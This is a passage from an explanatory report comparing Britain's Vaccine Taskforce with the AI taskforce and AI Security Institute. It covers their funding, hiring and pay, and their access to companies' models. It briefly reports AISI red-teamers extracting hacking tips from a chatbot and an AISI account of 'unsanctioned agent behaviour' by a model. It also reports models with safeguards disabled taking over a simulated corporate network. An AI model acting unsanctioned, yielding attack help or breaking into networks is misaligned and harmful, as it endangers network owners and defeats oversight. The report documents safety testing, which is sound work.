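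By the end of October 2021 the British regulator had approved four vaccines, all of them among the seven. If each of the seven had had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, four or more would have succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time. Either the VTF was too pessimistic about each vaccine, or the vaccines were likely to succeed or fail together because most targeted the same part of the virus, which turned out to be a good target. One pandemic is not enough to tell these explanations apart. In either case, the VTF's success is weak evidence that a government that buys seven long shots will usually get one that works.

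### What the £100 million for AI was for

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the AI taskforce, about 1.6 per cent of BEIS's £6.2 billion. This was much closer to the £91 million BEIS expected to spend on running the VTF up to 2022-23, which covered about 200 staff as well as lawyers and consultants. The AI taskforce therefore had roughly enough money to run an organisation like the VTF, but not to place orders as large as the VTF's.

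The AI taskforce did not need to place advance orders as the Vaccine Taskforce had, because companies were already building AI models at their own expense. Its closest equivalent to the vaccine portfolio was a set of research projects, some of which would presumably fail, at a small fraction of the cost.

The UK government did not break the sum down into salaries, computing and research contracts in either its April or its June announcement. The money was first meant for infrastructure and public services, and it is unclear how much of it was redirected to the taskforce's new mission.

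Salaries can't have used much of the £100 million in the first year. Jack Clark's proposed team of 15 to 20 people would have cost up to £4 million a year even at £200,000 each, including overheads. Computing is usually the largest cost of working with advanced AI models, but the government had set aside separate money for it. Its April announcement put the £100 million "on top of" about £900 million for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for British researchers. The taskforce was to help decide how to use this computing money.

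The £100 million and the £900 million were therefore separate, and the June announcement referred to the same £100 million. It is less clear how much of the £100 million was new, because the government called it "initial start-up funding" without saying what period it covered or whether it came from extra Treasury money or DSIT's existing budget.

Most of the taskforce's £100 million was probably unspent when it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) after six months. To spend it all in that time, the taskforce would have had to spend more than £16 million a month while it was still hiring its first researchers. British departments generally need the Treasury's agreement to keep money they have not spent by the end of the financial year in March, so the institute's early budget depended partly on how the Treasury treated what was left.

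### What "delegated authority" meant in 2023

In June the UK government promised to give both the AI taskforce and its chair the VTF's delegated authority. Read literally, this would have given Hogarth a power that Bingham never had as chair of the VTF. In 2020 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office raised the limits for BEIS, and officials and ministers on the two panels used them.

*Tech Monitor*'s report on Hogarth's appointment explained the phrase as the ability to make decisions, investments and policy suggestions with more agility than government usually allows. Anyone in government can suggest a policy without delegated authority, so the power to invest is the important part. The rules published with the taskforce's first progress report describe ordinary Treasury control, though they do not rule out a higher limit for DSIT or a faster committee.

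A higher limit might not have made much difference. If DSIT's limits were like BEIS's before the pandemic, a director-general could approve a £20 million contract, and a committee and ministers could approve £70 million without asking the Treasury. A taskforce with £100 million could then have spent nearly all of it below those limits. The more likely obstacles were the rule on novel or contentious spending, which many AI projects might trigger, and the Cabinet Office's check on commercial deals above £10 million.

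"Delegated authority" therefore probably meant that officials and ministers would deal with the taskforce's requests quickly because the Prime Minister wanted them to. That can help a new unit a great deal, but it is hard to pass on to a successor because it depends on the Prime Minister's interest and isn't written into any approval rules.

### Funding since 2023

Since DSIT's conditional offer in 2023 to keep up AISI's yearly funding, the government has announced larger sums, some of which overlap.

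| Announced or reported | Sum | What it was | Relation to other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the taskforce | Separate from about £900 million for computing |
| 2025 | £240 million | AISI's share of the spending review | Part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| May 2026 | £360 million | Total government backing for AISI | Probably includes the two sums above |
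| October 2026 | £120 million | "Additional" investment in AISI | Separate from other AI security projects |

The column adds up to £820 million, but that total counts a lot of the money twice. The £240 million came from the 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of DSIT's £2 billion for the action plan, which also paid for more computing for the AI Research Resource. If the money covers the three years from April 2026 for which the review set departments' day-to-day budgets, it comes to about £80 million a year.

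The £360 million appears in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026, without dates or a breakdown. The £100 million of 2023 and the £240 million of 2025 come to £340 million. The remaining £20 million may be funding for the years between, though that is a guess. The £240 million and the £120 million also add up to £360 million, but the government did not announce the £120 million until five months after the article was republished, so the figure probably does not include it.

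John Healey, the Chancellor, announced the £120 million on 24 October, four days before his Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £23 million "over the next three years" for the new AI Economics Institute but gives no period for the AISI money. If all of it is on top of the £360 million, the government has promised AISI and its predecessor about £480 million since 2023, or about 10 per cent of the £4.8 billion that BEIS expected to spend on the vaccines themselves.

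AISI's £120 million is separate from the other security money in the package. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, lists it beside £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. AISI therefore receives less than a third of the £415 million total that techUK reports for AI security. The Budget also gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI might have expected to do some of that work.

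The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI and Anthropic models. These credits should not be counted in AISI's budget or in the Treasury's accounts of cash spent. Their value depends on the companies' prices and on how much the lab uses the models.

AISI evidently spends most of its money on things other than pay. The Indian Express reported that it had about 100 employees and that those below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year. Even if every employee earned that much, salaries would total £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes. Computing, outside research and the specialised tests probably account for much of the rest, but the announcements do not include a breakdown.

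AISI is well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express. The newspaper compared this with AISI's £360 million (about $480 million), but that total covers several years. At an estimated £80 million a year, AISI's funding would still be more than ten times the American figure.

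### Whether the money became more secure

AISI's funding is more secure than the taskforce's was. The taskforce had a single sum, with no published plan for what would follow. AISI has a share of a multi-year spending review, and governments under three Prime Ministers from two parties have funded it. Burnham's government increased the institute's budget when it could have used the breakup of DSIT to cut it. Companies have also supported the institute's funding, and techUK asked for more in its Budget submission.

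The money still depends on ministers. They can reopen a spending review, and because the promise applies only while AISI can show a need, the Treasury judges whether there is one. The 2025 allocation was also part of the settlement of a ministry that no longer exists. Responsibility for AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, so its budget has to move too. The VTF's budget was much larger and better protected while it lasted, but the Treasury limited it from the start to a few financial years.

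It is harder to show that AISI gave up spending freedom in return. Its predecessor appears to have followed DSIT's normal rules despite what the government promised in June 2023, so AISI may never have had that freedom. Most of AISI's costs are regular, such as salaries and computing, so a predictable budget is more useful to it than fast approval.

In an emergency, however, a four-week approval process of the kind BEIS used before the pandemic would be too slow if AISI had to buy a large amount of computing or outside help. On 22 October 2026, for example, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, The Straits Times reported. The VTF had to wait until September 2020 for its higher limits. The Treasury could agree emergency limits for AISI and have a panel of ministers named in advance,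 which would cost almost nothing until the limits were needed.

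## Hiring specialists quickly

Money and fast approvals were little use to a taskforce without staff who could tell which projects were promising. Few British officials in early 2020 had assessed an experimental vaccine. In June 2023 DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. An open competition for each post would have taken months, so both taskforces found ways to hire without one.

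### Who worked for the VTF

The VTF's staff consisted of civil servants, members of the armed forces, people on loan from industry, and contractors. The UK Vaccine Taskforce listed eleven steering group members in December 2020, seven of whom worked for public bodies, mostly BEIS. Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, came from biotechnology. Ian McCubbin was a former senior vice president for manufacturing at the drug company GSK, and Steve Bates ran the BioIndustry Association, which represents British biotechnology companies.

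The VTF needed people who understood clinical trials, regulation, manufacturing and project management, but it didn't have to find all of them outside government. Industry experts joined on secondment to plan manufacturing, but according to the UK government's review, the people who led the negotiations with vaccine companies came from elsewhere in government. The steering group included Madelaine McTernan, a director at UK Government Investments, which manages the state's shareholdings in companies. Officials like her already had Civil Service jobs, so BEIS only had to persuade their managers to release them.

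Carroll and colleagues put the staff at about 180 when the first vaccine arrived and almost 250 at the peak. Official figures are a little higher. The VTF reported just over 200 staff in December 2020, and the UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group* gives 270 for September 2021. The 270 is probably a better guide to the peak than the insiders' later estimate of almost 250, because officials published it at the time. The VTF had signed the last of its seven original agreements ten months before the September 2021 count, so a smaller team chose the vaccines, and the VTF was largest when it was managing deliveries and boosters.

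Carroll and colleagues say the VTF's leaders chose people for their way of working as well as their knowledge. They regularly checked whether each person suited the job and acted quickly if not. This is easier with temporary staff, whom a manager can send back to their old employer. A separate team handled the reporting that Parliament and the Treasury expect from a large project, so the specialists could focus on their own work.

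### How secondments and contracts avoid ordinary recruitment

A department can bring in a specialist without an open competition through a secondment, in which a company, university or charity lends it an employee. The employee keeps their existing job and salary, and the department usually repays the employer some or all of the cost. Officials don't have to advertise the post or fit the person into a Civil Service grade. The secondment can begin as soon as the department, the employer and the employee agree.

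A contractor sells services to the department instead of joining it, so buying rules apply rather than hiring rules. Buying can also be slow, so the government sets up framework agreements, in which suppliers compete once for a place on a list and departments then order from them. BEIS ordered services for the VTF this way under the government's Management Consultancy Framework.

Critics attacked Bingham over the VTF's public relations consultants, and the government gave the same defence. In *Public Relations*, Solloway (2020), then a BEIS minister, told an MP that the VTF had contracted the specialists for a limited period, in line with existing practices and frameworks. That answer addresses whether officials followed the rules, but complying with a framework does not show that a department needs what it is buying.

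These shortcuts also reduce the protection that open competition gives against favouritism and conflicts of interest. McCubbin's former employer, GSK, was a partner in one of the seven vaccines the VTF ordered. A government that wants industry experts will usually have to accept some who have worked for its suppliers. The AI taskforce had the same difficulty in 2023 and had fewer suitable officials to bring in from other ministries.

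### The first eleven weeks in 2023

In April 2023, before Ian Hogarth arrived, Michelle Donelan recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join DSIT. He had three years' experience in frontier AI and was the department's only researcher in the field.

On 18 June, Hogarth posted an appeal on Twitter with a link to an online form. The form asked for people who had tested large language models, trained or adjusted them, or studied their effects on society, and it invited other suggestions. This let Hogarth see who was available before deciding what jobs to give them, whereas officials have to settle the post, grade and salary before placing a normal advertisement.

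Supporters shared the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum and similar websites. They thought the taskforce's main problem was a shortage of skilled people, and some feared that the government would not try again if this attempt failed. The summit was less than five months away, so Hogarth needed people who already knew how to do the work.

On 7 September Hogarth reported that the Frontier AI Taskforce had a growing team of researchers with "over 50 years of collective experience", compared with Rajkumar's three years. He called this a tenfold increase in "just 11 weeks" and planned another. Some of the researchers had come from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Others had worked for AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in California.

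The rise from three years of experience to fifty was nearly seventeenfold, so the claim understated it. But total years of experience are a poor measure of staff numbers, since five researchers with ten years each would reach fifty, and so would seventeen with about three years each. Hogarth did not give a headcount or make clear whether he included part-time staff. A team of either size would have been a large improvement on one person, and a team of seventeen would have been within the 15 to 20 staff that Jack Clark had recommended in July.

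Hogarth did not set out the researchers' contracts either, but he described the arrangements for several people by name.

| Person | Came from | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD research | Paused his studies to join DSIT |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director, while remaining an associate professor |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Helped to plan research before the summit |
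| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project | Secondment to develop tests of social effects |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Trail of Bits | Led the security company's joint work with the taskforce |

Only Rajkumar had clearly put aside his other work for a government job. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described Krueger's role as consultative. Like the VTF, the taskforce was borrowing much of its expertise, which was probably the only way to get so much by September.

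The taskforce also brought in whole organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Hogarth arranged to work closely with it before the summit. Trail of Bits was to study how frontier AI might affect cybersecurity, and the taskforce planned to work with Redwood Research and a team at RAND, an American research organisation. Hiring people to do this work would have taken far longer than signing agreements with existing teams.

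The expert advisory board took even less time, because its members did not have to leave their jobs. It began with seven:

- Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning
- Paul Christiano, a former head of language model alignment at OpenAI
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security
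- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who was also one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit.

Three of the seven board members came from national security, whose agencies held the secret knowledge the taskforce needed to judge whether a model's answers about weapons were dangerous. Bengio and Christiano could advise on research and may have helped to persuade other researchers that the work was serious. The taskforce still needed staff, however, because seven busy people could not run tests.

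New researchers also needed computing infrastructure to adjust models and study their inner workings. The taskforce worked with Downing Street's data science team, known as 10DS, to provide it, so the researchers could start before the taskforce had bought any of its own.

Hogarth gave much of the credit to civil servants. He said building the team of officials was as important as building the technical team, and praised Ollie Ilott's reputation for recruiting. Like the VTF, the taskforce needed people who understood government rules well enough to hire specialists quickly.

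### Pay, security clearance and visas

Hogarth called AI researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire, because money and attention were pouring into the field. The government could not match AI companies' pay, but it did go well above its usual scales. AISI pays technical staff a base salary in line with Civil Service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance" as part of their regular pay.

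In June 2024, DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered total pay of £65,000 to £135,000, including an allowance of up to £66,230. The next table compares an AISI advertisement from April 2025, Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, with the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, which was online in August 2026. The allowance is the total minus the base salary.

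| Level | Total pay in both years | Base salary in 2025 | Base salary in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 |

The allowance makes up almost half of the pay at the top level. Without it, AISI would have to offer its most senior researchers about £75,000. AISI also had permission to ignore the government's special pay framework for digital and technology staff, on the grounds that its work needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

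The table also shows a weakness in that total pay stood still while prices rose. Base salaries went up by 8 to 12 per cent, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. Staff gained only through their pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary and nothing on the allowance. At level 7 that contribution was worth about £21,600 a year in 2026.

The companies pay much more. The Indian Express reported that many AISI staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty". A package of $2 million would be about ten times AISI's top pay below senior leadership. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard, could have taken a technology job in San Francisco but joined AISI, where he leads the team that tries to break through the safeguards on AI models.

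AISI therefore competes on other terms, offering researchers access to models before release, plenty of computing power and the freedom to publish without having to develop a product. People who want to influence AI policy from inside government have few alternatives.

#### Nationality and visas

Civil Service jobs are normally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some people from other European countries and Turkey. Many of the researchers the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted were not eligible. In a 2024 advertisement for senior research scientists, AISI encouraged them to apply anyway and suggested that their current employer or a third organisation could second them to the institute. They could then work for AISI without becoming civil servants.

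By November 2026 the rules were more generous. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page said it could hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Policy and operations staff still had to meet the ordinary Civil Service rules.

#### Security vetting

AISI can do less about security vetting. Everyone must pass basic checks, including one for a criminal record, and some jobs require more. A candidate for the counter-terrorist check or security clearance usually needs to have lived in Britain for at least two recent years. Developed vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten years' residence.

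A researcher who moves from California can start testing models without the higher clearances if the role allows it, but may have to wait two years to see secret material. In 2024 AISI offered many jobs for only 12 to 24 months, so a contract could end before the researcher qualified. This makes it harder for government to compare a model's answers with classified information, which Clark had expected to be its advantage. Those comparisons probably depend on British staff from the security agencies working beside foreign researchers who know the models better.

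#### The selection process

The 2024 advertisement for senior research scientists labelled the posts "Temporary (not fair and open)", the government's term for jobs it fills without a full open competition. AISI still required applicants to write a statement explaining which technical projects the government most urgently needed, and then put them through up to six stages, including a coding test, a take-home task and several interviews.

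AISI saved time by considering applications as they arrived instead of waiting for a closing date. It also avoided rigid Civil Service interview formats, in which candidates describe their past behaviour under set headings. By 2026 its process for technical applicants resembled a technology company's more than a ministry's, with one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, including a conversation with its leaders.

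### Staff numbers and departures since 2023

In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees, who had come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. By October the institute said on its website that it had more than 100 technical staff and was growing quickly. Either it grew over the summer or one of the figures is imprecise, since the newspaper counted all employees and the institute counted only technical staff.

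The second tenfold increase Hogarth promised would have brought the team's combined experience to about 500 years. A hundred researchers with five years each would reach that, so AISI has probably kept the promise, though it took much longer than 11 weeks. The VTF had about 180 people within eight months, but it could draw on project managers and negotiators from across the Civil Service, and on executives from an established drug industry who were willing to help for a few months in an emergency. AISI has had to find much rarer specialists and keep them for years.

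The AI Security Institute has not kept all its leaders. In November 2026 its careers page described Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, its research director, as former members of staff. Jade Leung had stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September. In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors, either to replace Chris Summerfield, who had held the title after Gal, or to work alongside him.

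Departures of this kind do not necessarily mean that people were unhappy. Gal never left Oxford, so he was always likely to go back. A unit that hires people for fixed terms should also expect them to leave when their contracts end. A researcher who joined in mid-2024 on a two-year contract would have reached the end of it in mid-2026.

There is also some evidence of unhappiness among staff. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, summarised a Financial Times report that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave with stress. It said the intense schedule for testing unreleased models and fear of how fast the technology was advancing had caused the stress and damaged morale. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very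 stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The report also mentioned resignations, but these may have been at AI companies rather than at AISI.

Several absences matter in an institute of about 100 people, particularly when companies decide how much time it has to test a model. The VTF's staff also worked evenings and weekends, but they knew the race for a vaccine would end, which AISI's staff can't expect of AI development.

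Most of the hiring exceptions have survived. AISI still pays the allowance, takes people on secondment and consulting contracts, and recruits through open invitations. In October 2026, four of the eight listings on its job board were expressions of interest rather than advertisements for a particular job. The nationality rules loosened between 2024 and 2026. AISI's pay levels survived the break-up of DSIT in July, judging by the advertisement still online in August.

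The 2026 advertisement does not mention the length or type of contract, so it is less clear whether AISI still makes temporary appointments without a full open competition. But the pay and nationality rules are part of AISI's routine procedures, so they are less vulnerable to a change of Prime Minister than the "delegated authority" of June 2023. Inflation is a greater threat to the pay rules than a change of Prime Minister if AISI keeps total pay fixed.

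### Recruits from a narrow circle

In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, a British campaigning organisation called The Citizens attacked the taskforce's choice of people. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected that it included several followers of effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many prioritise the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. The Citizens accused the taskforce of concentrating on a distant apocalypse instead of the harm AI was already doing.

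Byline Times published the same investigation under the title *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), warning that private interests might unduly influence the group. Both complaints could apply to the same person, although people who fear that AI will kill everyone often want to restrain the companies building it. Being too close to the companies or too worried about extinction would each be a reason to want a wider range of people.

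There is good evidence that the taskforce drew its staff, partners and advisers from a narrow circle. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners of the taskforce and also supplied members of its research team. ARC Evals, another partner, belonged to the research centre that Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had co-founded. Hogarth had warned about "God-like AI", and his appeal for staff spread through forums whose readers shared that concern.

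The government's focus had also shifted. Its March 2023 white paper treated threats to humanity's survival briefly, as improbable but serious. Months later, the government was preparing an international summit that critics thought focused too heavily on those threats. Before the summit, it dismissed a separate board of eight independent advisers, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. That board had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, the kind of present-day problem The Citizens wanted the government to address.

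The circle was less uniform than The Citizens suggested. Three of the seven advisers came from the security services or the security side of government. Trail of Bits was a conventional cybersecurity company, and the two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project were there to work on social effects. Hogarth had also recruited people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though those hires support the other complaint, about industry ties.

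The taskforce does not appear to have answered the investigation directly. Its best defence is that it had very few people to choose from. In 2023 most people who had studied dangerous capabilities in frontier models worked for the companies that made them or for a few organisations worried about catastrophe. If Hogarth had refused to recruit from either, he would have had almost nobody able to do the job before the summit. The VTF had relied on biotechnology executives for the same reason.

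That defence was strongest in the first few months and has weakened as the field has grown. AISI has since widened its recruitment, and The Indian Express found weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers on its staff. Much of their work concerns dangers that people can take seriously without expecting human extinction, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and chatbots that change voters' opinions. The criticism of AISI's priorities still has force, because it dropped bias from its remit in 2025 and left that work to other teams.

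Pay also affects who applies. Someone who accepts £145,000 when a company is offering millions probably has a strong reason, and the belief that AI could be catastrophic is one of the strongest. The government therefore gets committed researchers for relatively little money, but they are more worried about AI than most experts and perhaps more likely to burn out. Higher pay would attract people with a wider range of views, but ministers would then have to explain to Parliament why some researchers earned several times as much as the Prime Minister.

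## What each taskforce could offer the companies it depended on

The VTF and AISI had staff who could judge vaccines and AI models, but both units depended on companies for the products themselves. The VTF could pay drug companies to develop and deliver vaccines, whereas AISI had to persuade AI companies to let government testers use their models before release.

### What the VTF brought to a negotiation

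The VTF needed to give vaccine companies reasons to deal with Britain. In 2020 almost every government wanted vaccines, so the companies could choose whom to supply first, and Britain was a fairly small customer by world standards. The National Audit Office found that when BEIS asked companies for data on their vaccines, some took longer than others to answer and a few never replied.

The most obvious thing the Vaccine Taskforce could offer companies was advance orders. BEIS paid them upfront, which helped them start manufacturing and run clinical trials. If the regulator approved the vaccine, the payment counted towards the price of the doses.

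The VTF also offered help with trials. A company testing a vaccine has to find thousands of volunteers quickly, in places where enough people are catching the disease. Britain had a single health service and a national registry of people willing to take part. BEIS told the Treasury that it wanted money for trials partly to make Britain more attractive to drug companies.

The same health service could use the doses once they arrived, so a supplier could be fairly confident that Britain would not leave its product in a warehouse. The Pfizer vaccine came in packs of 975 doses that had to stay between −80°C and −60°C, and each pack lasted five days after thawing. The NHS was planning to vaccinate up to 25 million people in England in 2021.

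BEIS hoped that paying for factories would strengthen its bargaining position too, but companies wanted them less than it expected. In May 2020 it announced £38 million for a site that could make 40 million doses by the end of the year. It then found it didn't need the site, and committed only £9 million, for training and equipment. No supplier wanted British manufacturing capacity for the first half of 2021. A £42 million deal to put vaccines into vials was more useful, and that work started in September 2020.

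The companies also wanted indemnities against legal claims, under which the government would pay compensation they would otherwise owe. Many asked for cover against every claim that might arise from side effects. Ministers refused, but agreed to cover a range of specific circumstances because the companies were working much faster than usual. An indemnity is a good bargaining tool because it removes a risk that a company can't easily measure, and may cost the government very little if the vaccine is safe. But these indemnities could have been very expensive, since most of the contracts set no limit on what Britain might pay.

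| Term | The five contracts signed by 8 December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Refund of the upfront payment if the regulator rejected the vaccine | Full in one, partial in two, none in two |
| Priority for Britain in deliveries | Four of the five |
| Indemnity with no upper limit | Four of the five |
| Rights to the vaccine's intellectual property | None |

Britain was mostly paying for priority access to vaccines, and that priority was limited. One company gave Britain priority only for the doses in its first order. Another gave it priority for doses made in Britain but not for doses imported to cover a shortfall. The auditors did not identify the companies or publish individual prices, because BEIS was still negotiating.

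### The agreement with AstraZeneca

The Oxford vaccine shows how these offers worked together. Before the VTF existed, BEIS was planning to pay for early manufacturing of a vaccine that University of Oxford scientists were designing. The university could not make and distribute hundreds of millions of doses itself, so it partnered with AstraZeneca, an Anglo-Swedish drug company based in Cambridge.

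In May 2020 the VTF reached an agreement with AstraZeneca for 100 million doses, and BEIS signed the contract in August. Britain had less than a full contract for about three months, but AstraZeneca had good reasons to keep its word. It had promised to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, so it needed customers who would share the cost of manufacturing before the trials had finished. BEIS shared that cost through the price it paid for the order. Work in Britain by Oxford Biomedica and at the Wockhardt plant in Wales gave the country its own supply chain.

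That supply chain mattered in January 2021, when AstraZeneca told the European Union that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned in the first quarter. The company's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain had reached its agreement three months before the EU and that the British factories would serve Britain first. EU officials disputed his reading of their contract, but this could not quickly get them the missing doses.

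### What the AI unit brought instead

The AI companies did not need the British government to share their costs, since they could raise far more than £100 million from investors. The taskforce also had no legal power to make them cooperate. It depended on a promise by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to provide access to their models. In June 2023 the government described this as early or priority access, and by September the Frontier AI Taskforce was calling it "deep model access".

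Neither phrase specified what the companies had to provide. A company can let testers send questions to a finished model, give them a version with the safeguards switched off, or explain how it trained the model. AISI's access was deep in some respects, but in May 2026 The Indian Express reported that its researchers still did not receive information about how companies trained and created their leading models.

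The government could offer its attention in return. In 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled that they told him AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. The three wanted governments to take the subject seriously, and Sunak was willing to do so. Companies could attend the summit that November while governments worked out a common view of their industry, and a company that had refused to work with the British government would have looked bad there.

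The AI taskforce could also offer classified knowledge, which Jack Clark had seen as government's advantage in testing for misuse. Companies cannot hire people to supply this knowledge, and AISI has continued to work with the security agencies that hold it.

Its technical skill became more valuable as the institute grew. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Xander Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The companies get a demanding test for free and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. AISI keeps much of its research private, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate but leaves the public less able to judge the results.

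A tester that relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests has a reason to avoid annoying them, a problem the VTF did not face to the same degree. AISI has still published unwelcome findings, including an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### Access during 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for testing, and published results six days after the announcement. In its letter to business leaders, the UK government said AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before. AISI also estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months,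 rather than every eight as it had previously estimated. AISI got early access to Mythos without placing an order, whereas the VTF had paid £914 million upfront for early access to vaccines.

The arrangement broke down within two months. In June President Trump imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required the company to deny them to foreign users. A peer said in a Lords debate that month, reported in Westminster Brief, that Anthropic had received less than 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers, including Americans. Coleman and Lawrence wrote that the controls also cut off AISI, and that British access was restricted for three weeks.

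Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and this time AISI did not get it at all. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did have access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release.

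The likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and had done the same with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". If so, the policy didn't always shut AISI out, since the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Andy Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations in New York two days before the report.

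In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. AISI also stressed its long-standing arrangements with the developers and its daily conversations with Anthropic. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reproduced part of the letter. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

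On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was about six weeks if it ended on 11 October.

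Kanishka Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the American government and the companies, at the United Nations and at the King's gathering for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Asked about it, Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

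| Model | Company | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic | Before any other non-American government body |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic | Before release, then interrupted by export controls |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Before public release |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Google | Testing under way on 12 October |
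| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | OpenAI | Before release |

The newest evidence is AISI's 1 December results from a test called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building a well-defended imitation of a company's computer network, and expected the test to last. The models had to take control of the company's research systems, starting without a password. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one failed each time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took a little over five hours.

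AISI depended on OpenAI for this result because it needed access that ordinary customers did not have. OpenAI told reporters that the institute had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, used the findings to urge British organisations to revise their risk assessments, but cautioned that the findings did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended network. The imitation network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router had given the models an easier start than AISI intended.

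AISI intends to repeat the test with other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Anthropic's part in that will be worth watching, because Narayan named none of its models in October and the December results covered only OpenAI's.

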